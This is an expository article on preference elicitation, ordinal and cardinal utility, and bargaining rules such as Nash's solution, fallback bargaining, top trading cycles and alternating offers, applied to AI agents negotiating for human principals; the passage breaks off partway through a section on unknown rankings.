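# Preference elicitation and ordinal utility for AI agents acting for human principals

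## Principals, delegates and rankings

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what someone wants by asking questions or observing choices. Economists and health researchers have long used it to study people who then make their own decisions. It has another use when an AI agent makes the decisions. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine AI agents as market participants that can search, negotiate and transact "on behalf of human principals". The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, the agent is the delegate, and the counterparty is the person or agent on the other side of the negotiation.

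A ranking of outcomes from best to worst is the easiest thing for a principal to supply. Most people can say that they would rather have the flat by the park than the flat above the bar. If asked how strongly they prefer it on a scale of 0 to 100, they will give a number, but they might well give a different one tomorrow. A ranking expresses ordinal preferences, which leave open how much better one outcome is than the next. Cardinal utility gives each outcome a number and makes the differences between the numbers meaningful, so going from 2 to 6 is twice as large an improvement as going from 6 to 8.

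### From a wish to a deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial with 69 of the company's own employees, covered every step from eliciting preferences to closing a sale. Claude, the company's language model, first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should haggle. Each employee's answers went into their delegate's system prompt (the standing instructions that a language model receives before it starts work). The delegates then posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed sales in a Slack channel. Nobody could step in, and the delegates did not check with their principals before agreeing to anything. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

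Each interview took less than ten minutes. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In a sense, his delegate had his taste exactly right, but a short interview can easily miss the difference between wanting a snowboard and wanting a second one.

Error can also enter earlier, in the person's own preferences. Decision theorists usually require a ranking to be complete and transitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Real people may violate both conditions. A tenant who has never weighed a balcony against a shorter commute may have no preference between them, but will probably answer if asked.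 Many philosophers don't regard such gaps as irrational, so long as the person could fill them without breaking transitivity. Cycles are worse, because a delegate instructed to rank A above B, B above C and C above A could pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money.

Another risk is that a delegate will misjudge offers its principal's answers didn't cover. *Project Deal* gave its delegates a few paragraphs of instruction and hundreds of possible trades, so the model had to extrapolate. A model that fills the gaps with what people in general like will do well for typical principals but badly for those with unusual preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of markets in which large language models (LLMs) make choices as people's proxies, treats consistency with the individual's preferences as a precondition for delegating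 important decisions.

A delegate can bargain badly even with perfect information about its principal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) isolates this step by fixing each side's objectives in a supply-chain negotiation and comparing the delegates' behaviour with the game-theoretic equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own strategy. An agent can fall short by giving value to the counterparty, destroying value through delay, or accepting a deal that leaves its principal worse off than no deal. A ranking is of little use for refusing bad offers unless it includes "no deal", the principal's walk-away point.

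A principal can't tell from a bad outcome alone whether the delegate had the wrong ranking or negotiated badly. A skilled negotiator with the wrong ranking will get excellent terms on a flat that isn't the one its principal would have chosen. The delegate usually knows even less about the counterparty's preferences, since the counterparty may have good reason not to disclose them.

### What the numbers mean

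A utility function u assigns a number u(A) to each outcome A. The function is ordinal if its numbers represent only the principal's ranking, so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the principal prefers A to B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a function exists for a finite list of outcomes exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

A utility function u that represents a ranking is never the only one that does. Applying a strictly increasing function f, meaning any rule that turns larger numbers into larger numbers, to every utility preserves the ranking. This is because f(u(A)) is greater than f(u(B)) exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). For example, three outcomes ranked from best to worst can have utilities (3, 2, 1), (9, 4, 1) or (1000, 2, −5). The sizes of the gaps between utilities depend on this arbitrary choice of numbers, not on the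 ranking.

Cardinal utility permits far fewer changes to the numbers than ordinal utility does. One may only multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve the ratio of any two differences in utility.

The standard way to give meaning to the gaps between utilities is to use gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. For any outcome in between, they consider a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the probability at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and getting that outcome for certain. They proved that if a person's preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and satisfy independence, then the person always prefers the gamble with the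 higher average utility, and the utilities are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Even these numbers describe only one person's preferences. Two people may rank the options identically and accept the same gambles, even though one sees the options as ranging from torment to bliss and the other finds them all a bit disappointing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that without further assumptions neither kind of utility supports comparisons between people. This limit matters a lot in bargaining, which always involves at least two people.

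### Three flats

Suppose a principal ranks three flats, A first, then B, then C. The delegate has an offer of B that expires tonight. If it declines, it will get either A or C, with equal probability. Should it accept B?

Suppose a principal has cardinal utilities of (10, 9, 0) for A, B and C, so B is nearly as good as A and C is far worse. Taking B is worth 9 and holding out is worth the average of 10 and 0, which is 5, so the delegate should take B. A second principal has utilities of (10, 1, 0) and finds only A satisfactory. Taking B is now worth 1 and holding out is still worth 5, so the delegate should hold out. Both principals gave the same ranking, so the delegate cannot determine from it which of them it works for.

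The first principal should gamble only if the chance of getting A is above 90%, and the second whenever it is above 10%. The two therefore need opposite decisions at any chance between those figures, not only at even odds. Delegates face this kind of gamble in nearly every negotiation, when they decide whether to turn down an offer in the hope of a better one.

The delegate could fill in the missing numbers by spacing the ranks evenly, which gives (10, 5, 0). It would then value B and the gamble equally, so the slightest change in the odds would decide its choice, even though the principal never endorsed the even spacing. Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, note that such conversions are common among negotiating agents that start from rankings, and that they rest on "non-trivial assumptions".

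A better repair is to also ask whether the principal would rather have B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. The principal is still only comparing two options and doesn't have to give a number. The answer shows whether B's utility is above or below the midpoint between the utilities of A and C, which is all this delegate needs. So easy questions can yield cardinal information, provided that some of them are about gambles.

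A ranking alone can settle some risky choices. If the principal prefers B to C, the delegate should choose B over an even chance of B or C, however strong that preference is, because the gamble can never turn out better than B and may turn out worse.

### For and against asking for rankings

The usual argument for rankings is that they take people less effort to provide. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (2018), an earlier version of the Hazon paper, states without qualification that rankings "reduce cognitive burden and are easier to elicit". The introduction to the 2024 version presents the ease of elicitation as an assumption. Neither passage reports a measurement of effort.

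Evidence from medicine suggests that people can provide cardinal values, but that doing so takes considerable mental effort. Agencies that advise on which treatments a health system should fund often need cardinal values for states of health. One way to get them is the time trade-off, which asks people how many years in full health would be as good to them as a longer period of illness. In a global survey of such agencies, *What do HTA agencies need for generating health-related quality of life evidence?*, 55 respondents named the time trade-off as the more suitable method, and its cardinal results were a common reason. Respondents also often named its high cognitive burden as a drawback. The survey records the views of the agencies, not of the people who had to answer the time trade-off questions.

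Scores and comparisons can differ in accuracy as well as effort. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) tested both on a variety of tasks and found that individual scores were often significantly noisier than individual comparisons. Comparisons gave better final estimates when their noise was low enough, which was not always the case. If people compared two things by silently scoring both, scores would be at least as informative, because the comparisons could be worked out from them and processing data adds no information. But people may not compare things this way. The study used judgements gathered through crowdsourcing platforms, such as how relevant an item is, and its findings may not hold for something like a person's taste in flats.

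As the example of the flats shows, rankings record neither the intensity of preferences nor attitudes to risk. The missing intensity causes another problem in multi-issue negotiations. A tenant who ranks low rent above a long lease, and a long lease above a parking space, has not said how much extra rent a parking space is worth. A complete ranking of whole packages would contain the answer, but it would no longer be easy to elicit. Five issues with four options each make 1,024 packages, and sorting them by pairwise comparison alone would take roughly 9,000 questions. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for AI agents to depend on how users trade decision quality against effort saved, and an interview longer than the negotiation saves no effort.

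In practice, the delegate usually has only part of a ranking or part of a set of numerical utilities, and must decide what to assume about the rest.

### Measuring how good a deal is

Researchers score deals in several ways, some of which require more assumptions than others. Suppose the counterparty in the flats example is a letting agency that would most like to get rid of C, then B, then A. Suppose also that the agency has cardinal utilities too, and that failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to each side, so each side's utility from a deal is also its gain over its walk-away point.

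| Deal | Gain, first tenant | Gain, second tenant | Gain, agency | Joint gain, first / second tenant | Nash product, first / second tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 / 12 | 20 / 20 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 6 | 15 / 7 | 54 / 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Rankings are enough to check this. All three flats pass for either tenant, because the tenant and the agency rank them in opposite orders. A fourth flat that both sides ranked below B would fail. As the table shows, the test is undemanding, since it rules out wasteful deals but doesn't determine how the benefits are split between the parties.

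It also depends on excluding gambles from the possible deals. A coin toss between A and C is worth 5 to either tenant and 6 to the agency. The second tenant prefers that to B and the agency is no worse off, so B would no longer be efficient, though it would still be efficient with the first tenant. Hazon and colleagues exclude lotteries as offers because, they argue, most real negotiations don't include them. This lets them use Pareto efficiency with rankings alone.

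The share of the maximum joint gains is the sum of both sides' gains divided by the largest total that any available deal offers. With the first tenant, B scores 100%. With the second, it scores 7 out of 12, or 58%, and A is best. This measure needs cardinal utility and a common unit for the two parties. Multiplying the agency's numbers by ten doesn't change its preferences, but it makes C the best deal for the first tenant and the agency together, with a total of 100 against 69 for B. If both sides care only about money, money is the common unit. An experimenter who writes the payoffs for both sides can stipulate one. For two real people with mixed motives, it is hard to say what the sum means.

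The Nash product multiplies the gains instead of adding them, so it favours deals in which the gains are both large and balanced. John Nash proposed it as what a reasonable bargain should maximise. Calculating it requires cardinal utilities and the walk-away points, but not a common unit. If the agency's numbers are all multiplied by ten, every product grows tenfold and the order of the deals doesn't change. B ranks first for the first tenant and A for the second.

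The last measure scores how well the delegate knows its principal, regardless of the deal. With n outcomes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the pairwise agreement rate p is the share of those pairs that the delegate's ranking and the principal's put in the same order. Statisticians more often report Kendall's tau, which is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total. Without ties, tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Random guessing gives an average tau of 0 and an average p of one half. The 61% agreement in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market in second-hand books, corresponds to a tau of 0.22.

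The value of p depends only on rankings, and every pair counts equally. If a delegate wrongly believes that its principal prefers B to A but is right about everything else, it agrees with its principal on two of the three pairs, whichever tenant it serves. Given a free choice between A and B, it will choose B, which gives the first tenant 1 point less utility than A would and the second tenant 9 points less.

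## What bargaining theory can decide from rankings alone

If a delegate and its counterparty know only how each side ranks every possible deal, whether they can settle on a reasonable one depends mostly on what they are bargaining over. Rankings aren't enough to settle a price, or anything else that can take any value in a range. Choosing from a short list of options is much easier, and people who each have one object to swap can do very well with rankings alone.

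### Why Nash needed numbers

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the standard account of what two parties should agree on. Nash assumed that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and he set the utility of no deal at 0 for each. He then looked for a rule that meets four conditions. The deal must be Pareto-efficient. If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. Rescaling either party's utilities must not change the deal, nor must removing options the parties did not choose.

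The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is to pick the deal with the highest Nash product. To prove this, we rescale the utilities so that this deal gives each party 1. No other available deal can then give the two parties more than 2 in total, because a gamble with a small chance of that deal and the first deal otherwise would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry require utilities of 1 and 1. Removing the extra options must not change the choice, so the rule must pick the same deal from the original set.

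The proof relies on gambles and on rescaling, so it needs cardinal utility. Kıbrıs's *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008) uses an example to show how much the utility numbers matter. A country that wants to join the European Union is negotiating the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that it will charge on EU goods. The country wants a high tariff and the EU a low one, and both prefer any tariff to no deal. If their utilities are t and 1 − t, the Nash product is highest at a tariff of 1/2. If the country's utility is √t instead, the product is highest at 1/3.

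The country ranks tariffs in the same order in both cases, but with √t it dislikes risk and would accept a guaranteed tariff of 1/4 in place of a coin toss between 0 and 1. Under Nash's rule, a party gets a larger share the more willing it is to take risks. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2014) describes two people dividing a cake, one with utility equal to their share and the other with utility equal to the square of theirs. The second person, who likes risk, gets two-thirds of the cake.

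So a delegate that has only a ranking and guesses the utilities is also guessing its principal's share. It has a motive to understate its principal's caution. In the tariff example, Kıbrıs shows that each side does at least as well by claiming to be less cautious than it is, whatever the other side reports.

### Shapley's impossibility result

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, published in 1969, showed that no satisfactory bargaining rule for two parties can depend on rankings alone. Such a rule must give the same deal when we replace either party's utilities with any others in the same order. As Kıbrıs states the result, when two parties bargain over infinitely many possible deals, the only rules that meet this condition always produce no deal or always let the same party dictate.

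The tariff example shows why. Suppose the country's utility is t, the EU's is 1 − t, and a rule picks a tariff of 1/2, which gives each side utility 1/2. We can also write the country's utility as √t and the EU's as 1 − √t. Neither side's ranking changes, so the tariff should stay at 1/2. But the two utilities still add up to 1 at every tariff and still run from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs of utilities are the same as before. A rule that works from utilities must therefore give each side 1/2 again, which now requires √t = 1/2, or a tariff of 1/4. The same contradiction arises for every tariff strictly between 0 and 1, so the rule can choose only 0, 1 or no deal.

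Shapley thought this reflected something real about bargaining, in which people must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rule can use only the parties' utilities and not the tariff itself. Two diplomats might well settle on 1/2 because it is halfway, and rewriting their utility functions wouldn't change the halfway point.

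The result also fails for three parties. *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players* (Samet and Safra, 2005) describes a rule that Shapley found for that case. The rule first finds a target for each party, such that any two parties could reach their targets if the third got only its walk-away utility. It then treats the three targets as new walk-away utilities, whether or not all three are attainable together, and repeats the calculation. If three people are dividing a cake, the targets are 1/2 each, then 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, approaching 1/3. The calculation uses only which levels of utility the parties can reach together, so relabelling those levels doesn't change the outcome.

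With two people, the same procedure never settles on a division. Each person's first target is the whole cake, since the other gets nothing. The next targets are zero, then the whole cake again, and so on forever. Samet and Safra extend the rule to larger groups, but that doesn't help a delegate that faces one counterparty. *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) reports that even with three parties, no rule based on rankings satisfies Nash's other three conditions. It keeps efficiency and symmetry by weakening the condition about disappearing options.

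### Short lists

Shapley's argument requires a continuous range because it involves moving one tariff into the place of another. This can't be done on a finite list, where the third-best of five outcomes is still third-best under any relabelling that preserves the order. A rule can therefore refer to positions on the list, and many such rules exist.

The best-known bargaining procedure that uses only rankings is fallback bargaining, named by Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour. Both sides start with their first choices. If these differ, each side adds its second choice, then its third, and so on until some outcome appears on both lists. Suppose a principal ranks five outcomes A, B, C, D, E and the counterparty ranks them D, C, E, B, A. After two steps, the principal's list is A, B and the counterparty's is D, C, so they have no outcome in common. At the third step the principal adds C, which the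 counterparty has already listed, so C is the deal.

| Outcome | Outcomes ranked below it by the principal | Outcomes ranked below it by the counterparty | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 0 |

As the table shows, C also has the highest minimum score if each side scores an outcome by how many others it ranks lower. *Reason-Based Choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2009) defines the rule this way. The rule always gives a Pareto-efficient outcome, and neither side has to accept an outcome below the middle of its list, because any two sets of three outcomes out of five must overlap. It can produce ties, as when two parties rank four outcomes in opposite orders and the two middle outcomes turn up at the same step. The paper also notes that the rule has a foundation in a procedure similar to one that the US Federal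 Mediation and Conciliation Service recommends to parties in a dispute.

The scores measure only how many other options happen to be on the list, even though they look like utilities. Suppose the counterparty adds three new options, F, G and H, which it ranks just below D and which the principal ranks last. Both sides prefer D to all three, so neither would agree to any of them. But the counterparty's list is now D, F, G, H, C, E, B, A. The first overlap comes at the fourth step, and the deal is D, the counterparty's first choice, instead of C. Anyone who lets delegates bargain this way should therefore care a lot about who writes the list.

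De Clippel and Eliaz treat a milder version of this sensitivity as a feature. Shoppers often become keener on a product when a clearly inferior version of it appears next to it, and one of the conditions from which they derive the rule has the same effect. Suppose outcomes A and B tie, and someone adds an option that is worse for both sides than A but not worse for both than B. A then wins. This may describe well how people choose, but it is worrying in a procedure that decides what a principal gets.

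In fallback bargaining, the parties can also rank "no deal" and refuse anything below it. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* uses a variant of this kind, the rational compromise rule, as the benchmark for its negotiation protocol. But a party can lie about where it ranks "no deal". In the original example, suppose the principal falsely claims to prefer no deal to anything it ranks below B. If the counterparty honestly prefers B to no deal, the result is B, which is better for the principal than C. If the counterparty also bluffs and refuses everything it ranks below C, the first outcome on both lists is no deal.

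Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, return to continuous ranges and apply the same idea there. They score a deal for each party by the share of possible deals that the party ranks below it, and define a compromise as a deal whose lowest score is as high as possible. When deals are points on a line from 0 to 1 and each party prefers points closer to its ideal, ideals of 0 and 1 give a compromise of 1/2. Ideals of 0 and 1/2 give a compromise of 1/3, which each party prefers to two-thirds of the line.

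Echenique and Núñez also give a procedure for reaching the compromise without an arbitrator who knows the rankings. One party offers a set of deals. The other either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose. If the country in the tariff negotiation offers the range from 0.7 to 1, the EU will reply with the range from 0 to 0.3, which is just as wide, and the country will choose 0.3. The country does best by offering the range from 0.5 to 1, from which the EU picks 0.5. They prove that this procedure always leads to a compromise if both parties look ahead correctly.

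This avoids Shapley's result by using information his argument excludes, namely the deals themselves and a measure of how large a set of deals is. The parties have to agree on that measure. The compromise is 1/2 if they weight all tariffs equally, but 1/4 if they measure ranges by the square root of the tariff, which is the same shift as in Shapley's argument. Equal weighting seems natural enough for a tariff, but I doubt there is an obvious measure for a contract that covers price, delivery and liability.

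Their procedure also has no walk-away option, which they leave for future work. A delegate that doesn't know the counterparty's ranking can't look ahead in the way the proof requires.

### Swapping one object each

Rankings work best when each person owns one object, wants exactly one, and no money changes hands. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf studied this market in 1974, using a procedure now known as top trading cycles, which they credited to David Gale. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite object, possibly themselves. If you follow the pointing from person to person, you eventually return to someone you have already passed, so there is always at least one cycle. The people in a cycle each take their favourite object and leave. The others repeat this with the remaining objects until nobody is left.

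Take four people with second-hand books, the goods traded in Anthropic's *Project Swap*.

| Trader | Brings | Ranking, best first | Leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | atlas | cookbook, biography, atlas, dictionary | biography |
| Ben | biography | dictionary, biography, cookbook, atlas | dictionary |
| Cara | cookbook | cookbook, atlas, biography, dictionary | cookbook |
| Dan | dictionary | cookbook, atlas, dictionary, biography | atlas |

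In the first round, Ann and Dan point to Cara, Ben points to Dan, and Cara points to herself. Cara is a cycle of one, so she keeps her cookbook and leaves. Ann and Dan then point to their second choices. Ann points to Ben, Ben to Dan and Dan to Ann, and all three trade. Delegates that only bargain in pairs would have missed this trade, because in any swap between two of the three, one person would have ended up with a book they like less than their own.

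Sönmez and Ünver (2011) explain in *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* that the procedure leaves nobody with something worse than what they brought, and that the result is Pareto-efficient. The result is also in the core, which means that no group could do better by trading their original objects only among themselves. Roth and Postlewaite showed in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that there is exactly one such result when nobody is indifferent between two objects.

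Nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking, either. Books that leave the market before Ann does are in cycles that don't include her, and she can't break up those cycles by changing her ranking. When her turn comes, she gets her favourite of the remaining books. So a delegate in this market needs only its principal's honest ranking and gains nothing from knowing anyone else's. According to Sönmez and Ünver, no other procedure based on reported rankings is efficient, safe for every participant and proof against lying.

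The procedure never has to weigh Ann's gain against Dan's, because ownership determines who gets what. Its drawback is that it ignores how strong preferences are. Even if Dan desperately wanted the cookbook and Cara only slightly preferred it to the atlas, she would still keep it. If they could use money, Dan could pay her to swap.

### Items and bundles

These guarantees depend on each person trading a single object. If people own several, no procedure can guarantee both an efficient outcome and that nobody loses by taking part or gains by lying, even if everyone compares bundles by their best item first. A more basic problem is that a delegate can't tell from a ranking of items how its principal ranks bundles.

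Rankings of individual items don't always determine whether a division is efficient, even if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Suppose Alice ranks a sofa first, then a desk, then a lamp, while George ranks the sofa first, then the lamp, then the desk. Alice gets the sofa and George gets the other two. If Alice values the sofa, desk and lamp at 8, 7 and 6 and George values them at 7, 1 and 2, the division is inefficient, because swapping everything would take Alice from 8 to 13 and George from 3 to 7. The same rankings also fit values of 12, 4 and 2 for Alice and 6, 3 and 4 for George. With those values, the division is efficient, and the same swap would take Alice from 12 down to 6 and George from 7 down to 6.

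With bundles, even Pareto efficiency can depend on numbers that the delegate doesn't have, although it needs only rankings of whole deals. Some divisions are efficient for any positive values that fit the rankings, such as giving Alice the sofa and the desk and George the lamp, but George may be unhappy with that division.

In a larger example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack have nine goods between them and no money, so there are 512 possible trades. By Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The book is Jack's favourite, worth 4 to him. If it were worth 10, both men would rank the nine goods exactly as before, but by Nash's rule Bill would now keep the ball, and the gains would be 14 and 10. A delegate who knew both men's rankings of the goods perfectly, but not the values behind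 them, couldn't tell which trade to propose.

### How much welfare rankings can lose

In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, a measure of this kind of loss. A rule's distortion is the largest ratio, across all utilities that fit the rankings, of the total utility of the best outcome to that of the outcome the rule picks. To make the totals meaningful, researchers usually assume that each person has one unit of utility to spread over all the outcomes. This is a substantial assumption because it treats everyone as having the same amount at stake.

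Suppose the principal ranks three outcomes A, B, C, the counterparty ranks them B, A, C, and a rule picks A. In the worst case, the principal is almost indifferent and values each outcome at about 1/3, while the counterparty cares only about B. A is worth 1/3 in total and B is worth 4/3, so the distortion is 4. Picking B has the same worst case with the roles reversed, and C could be worth nothing to either party. With m outcomes, the same reasoning gives a distortion of m + 1. No rule that picks a single outcome can guarantee a lower distortion, and always picking one party's favourite guarantees m + 1.

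A coin toss between the two parties' favourite outcomes does much better. If the principal's favourite is worth p to the principal and the counterparty's is worth q to the counterparty, no outcome can be worth more than p + q in total, and the coin toss is worth at least (p + q)/2 on average. Its distortion is therefore at most 2, however many outcomes there are.

In elections with many voters, the losses can be larger. With m options, picking the one with the most first places has a distortion of at most m². At least a fraction 1/m of voters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. Its average value is therefore at least 1/m², and no option can average more than 1. No deterministic rule improves on this bound by more than a constant factor. If the rule can use a lottery, the best achievable distortion grows only with the square root of m.

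Adding a few numbers to the rankings can greatly reduce distortion. In the two-party case, suppose each party reports what share of its one unit its favourite is worth, and the favourite with the higher reported share is chosen. That outcome is worth at least half of p + q, so two numerical answers reduce the distortion from m + 1 to 2 without a coin toss. Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues found that a similar approach works for large groups. If the number of numerical questions per person grows with the square of the logarithm of m, the distortion can stay below a constant however long the list is. This supports asking a principal for a ranking first and then for a handful of numbers. However, it assumes honest answers, and a delegate has a reason to exaggerate when the higher number decides the outcome.

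Distortion describes the worst case, which may be rare. In the example with three outcomes, a rule that picks A can guarantee only a quarter of the best total. Suppose instead that each party's utilities are random, and that every split of its one unit of utility that fits its ranking is equally likely. The average total from picking A is then 87% of the average total from picking the better of A and B each time. The coin toss also averages 87%, so its better guarantee of half the best total doesn't improve the average deal. Real principals don't draw their utilities at random, so neither the worst case nor the average predicts how well a delegate with a ranking will do for them.

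## Alternating offers between parties who only rank outcomes

Fallback bargaining needs someone to collect both rankings and apply the rule. Two delegates usually have no such person, so they make each other offers. In *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, Sefi Erlich, Noam Hazon and Sarit Kraus showed in 2018 that a simple exchange of offers can lead self-interested delegates to almost the same deals, provided each knows the other's ranking. They also worked out what a delegate can secure for its principal when it doesn't know the other's ranking. The 2024 version, with Ariel Rosenfeld as a fourth author, adds an experiment with 150 people.

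### One chance per deal

The economist Nejat Anbarci devised the protocol and called it voting by alternating offers and vetoes. Two parties each rank the same list of m possible deals, without ties. One party, the opener, offers a deal from the list. If the other party accepts it, the negotiation ends. If the other party rejects it, that deal is removed from the list and the party that rejected it makes the next offer. The parties can offer the remaining deals in any order, but they can't offer gambles. If they reject every deal but one, they get the last one, so the negotiation lasts at most m rounds.

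Each rejection vetoes a deal, so it takes m − 1 vetoes to reduce m possible deals to one. If m is odd, each party has (m − 1)/2 vetoes. If m is even, the second party has m/2 and the opener has one fewer, because the second party responds first. A party with k vetoes can always avoid its k worst deals by rejecting them when the counterparty offers them and never offering them itself.

All this assumes that both parties prefer every deal on the list to no deal. A tenant who would rather stay put than take the last remaining flat would have to take it anyway. Adding "no deal" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the counterparty can veto that too. A delegate should therefore agree to the protocol only after removing every deal its principal considers worse than no deal.

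### Four flats ranked in opposite orders

Suppose a tenant ranks four flats A, B, C, D from best to worst, a letting agency ranks them in the reverse order, and the tenant makes the first offer. We can find the result by backward induction, starting from the end of the negotiation.

When two flats are left, the responding party gets the one it prefers, because it can accept the flat offered or reject it and get the other. The tenant makes the offer at that stage, so the agency chooses.

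When three flats are left, say B, C and D, the agency makes the offer. If the agency offers D, the tenant will reject it, and the agency will choose C over B. If the agency offers C, the tenant will accept, because rejecting it would leave B and D, and the agency would choose D. If the agency offers B, the tenant will gladly accept. So the agency can't do better than C, the middle flat. The same reasoning leads to the middle flat for any other three.

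The tenant can now work out what each opening offer leads to.

| Tenant's first offer | Result if the agency rejects it | Agency's best response | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Reject | C |
| B | C | Reject | C |
| C | B | Accept | C |
| D | B | Accept | D |

The tenant can't do better than C, its third choice and the agency's second. If the agency opens instead, the same argument with the roles swapped gives B. The opener does worse in both cases because it has one veto and the other party has two.

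Adding a fifth flat that both sides rank last would reverse this. The tenant could open by offering that flat, which the agency would have to reject. The agency would then make the first offer on the four original flats, and the deal would be B instead of C, a gain of one place in the tenant's ranking.

### Playing with full knowledge

Erlich, Hazon and Kraus give strategies that work for any number of deals. In each round, a delegate makes two lists, one for each party, of the deals at the bottom of that party's ranking that it still has enough vetoes to avoid. If a deal is on both lists, the delegate offers it. Otherwise, the delegate offers the remaining deal that the counterparty ranks last.

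A delegate responds to an offer by working out which deal would remain if both sides kept making offers this way and rejected them all. It accepts the offer if its principal likes it at least as much as that deal.

These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that neither party can gain by deviating at any point, even after someone has made a mistake. Anbarci had already shown that every such equilibrium leads to the same deal.

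If n deals remain, the parties have n − 1 vetoes between them. When the parties' lists of avoidable deals don't overlap, they cover all but one of the remaining deals, and that one must be the result. When k deals are on both lists, k + 1 deals are on neither. The parties then use up the deals on both lists first, and who gets the better result can depend on whose turn it is when those deals run out.

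In the previous section's example of fallback bargaining, the principal ranked five outcomes A, B, C, D, E and the counterparty ranked them D, C, E, B, A. Each has two vetoes, so the principal can avoid D and E and the counterparty can avoid A and B. That leaves C whoever opens, though the sequence of offers can vary. If the principal opens and both follow the strategies, they offer A, E, B and D in turn, reject them all and end up with C. But the principal could also open with C, and the counterparty would accept, since rejecting it would lead to B.

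With m possible outcomes, searching the whole tree of possible negotiations takes at least on the order of 2^m steps. Anbarci's earlier method takes at least on the order of m² steps, and the new one takes time proportional to m. For the 1,024 contract packages from the first section, these figures are roughly a 309-digit number, a million and a thousand. The new method therefore makes the computation manageable for a delegate, but getting a principal to rank 1,024 packages is much harder, and the negotiation could then take 1,024 rounds.

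### The rational compromise rule

The protocol nearly implements the rational compromise rule from Kıbrıs and Sertel's *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (2006). The rule first discards every deal that either party ranks below reaching no deal. It then applies fallback bargaining to the rest and picks every deal in the first overlap, which always contains one or two deals.

The first step can change the outcome. Suppose one party ranks the options A, B, C, D, E, no deal, and the other ranks them E, no deal, D, C, B, A. Fallback bargaining over the full list picks C and D, although the second party would rather walk away than take either. The rational compromise is E, because it is the only deal that both parties prefer to no deal, even though the first party likes it least of the five.

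Kıbrıs and Sertel defend the underlying idea of compromise by proving that fallback bargaining is the only rule that meets a set of conditions. The rule must ignore the names of the parties and the deals, and its result must be Pareto-efficient. If new deals appear that both parties prefer to the current result, both must end up better off. If both parties rank the chosen deal equally high and one of them comes to like it even more, it must remain the choice. Fallback bargaining coincides with rational compromise whenever every deal is better than no deal.

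The protocol's equilibrium deal is always one that the rational compromise rule picks. When the rule picks two deals, the protocol selects only one of them, and the order of moves can decide which. With the four flats, the rule picks B and C, and the result depends on who makes the first offer. This is why Erlich, Hazon and Kraus say that the protocol "almost completely" implements the rule.

The protocol's outcome still doesn't depend on how much anyone cares. In the first section's example with three flats, the outcome is B for both tenants, whoever makes the first offer, even though A has the higher Nash product for the second tenant.

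Other procedures reach similar compromises in fewer steps. Barberà and Coelho (2022), in *Compromising on Compromise Rules*, propose three in which one party draws up a shortlist and the other chooses from it. According to Echenique and Núñez, these take at most four stages. They are also robust to someone adding candidates strategically, and the example of the fifth flat suggests that this robustness is useful.

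Shortlists can favour whoever writes them, though. In *Two Person Bargaining Mechanisms* (2022), Bol, Laslier and Núñez had pairs of people bargain over five options in a laboratory. When one person shortlisted three options and the other chose from them, the results were highly efficient, but the one who wrote the shortlist appeared to gain an advantage as people became more experienced. A procedure in which both people vetoed several options at once was less efficient.

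### When the other ranking is unknown

Erlich, Hazon and Kraus look for strategies that a delegate can use without knowing the counterparty's ranking or assigning a probability to each possible one. They avoid these probabilities because seven deals can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and the delegate may have no good basis for choosing the numbers.

The most demanding standard considered is an ex-post equilibrium. Each party's strategy can depend only on its own ranking, but must be a best response whatever the other party's ranking is. A delegate with such a strategy would gain nothing from learning the other party's ranking. However, no pair of strategies meets this standard at every stage of the negotiation.

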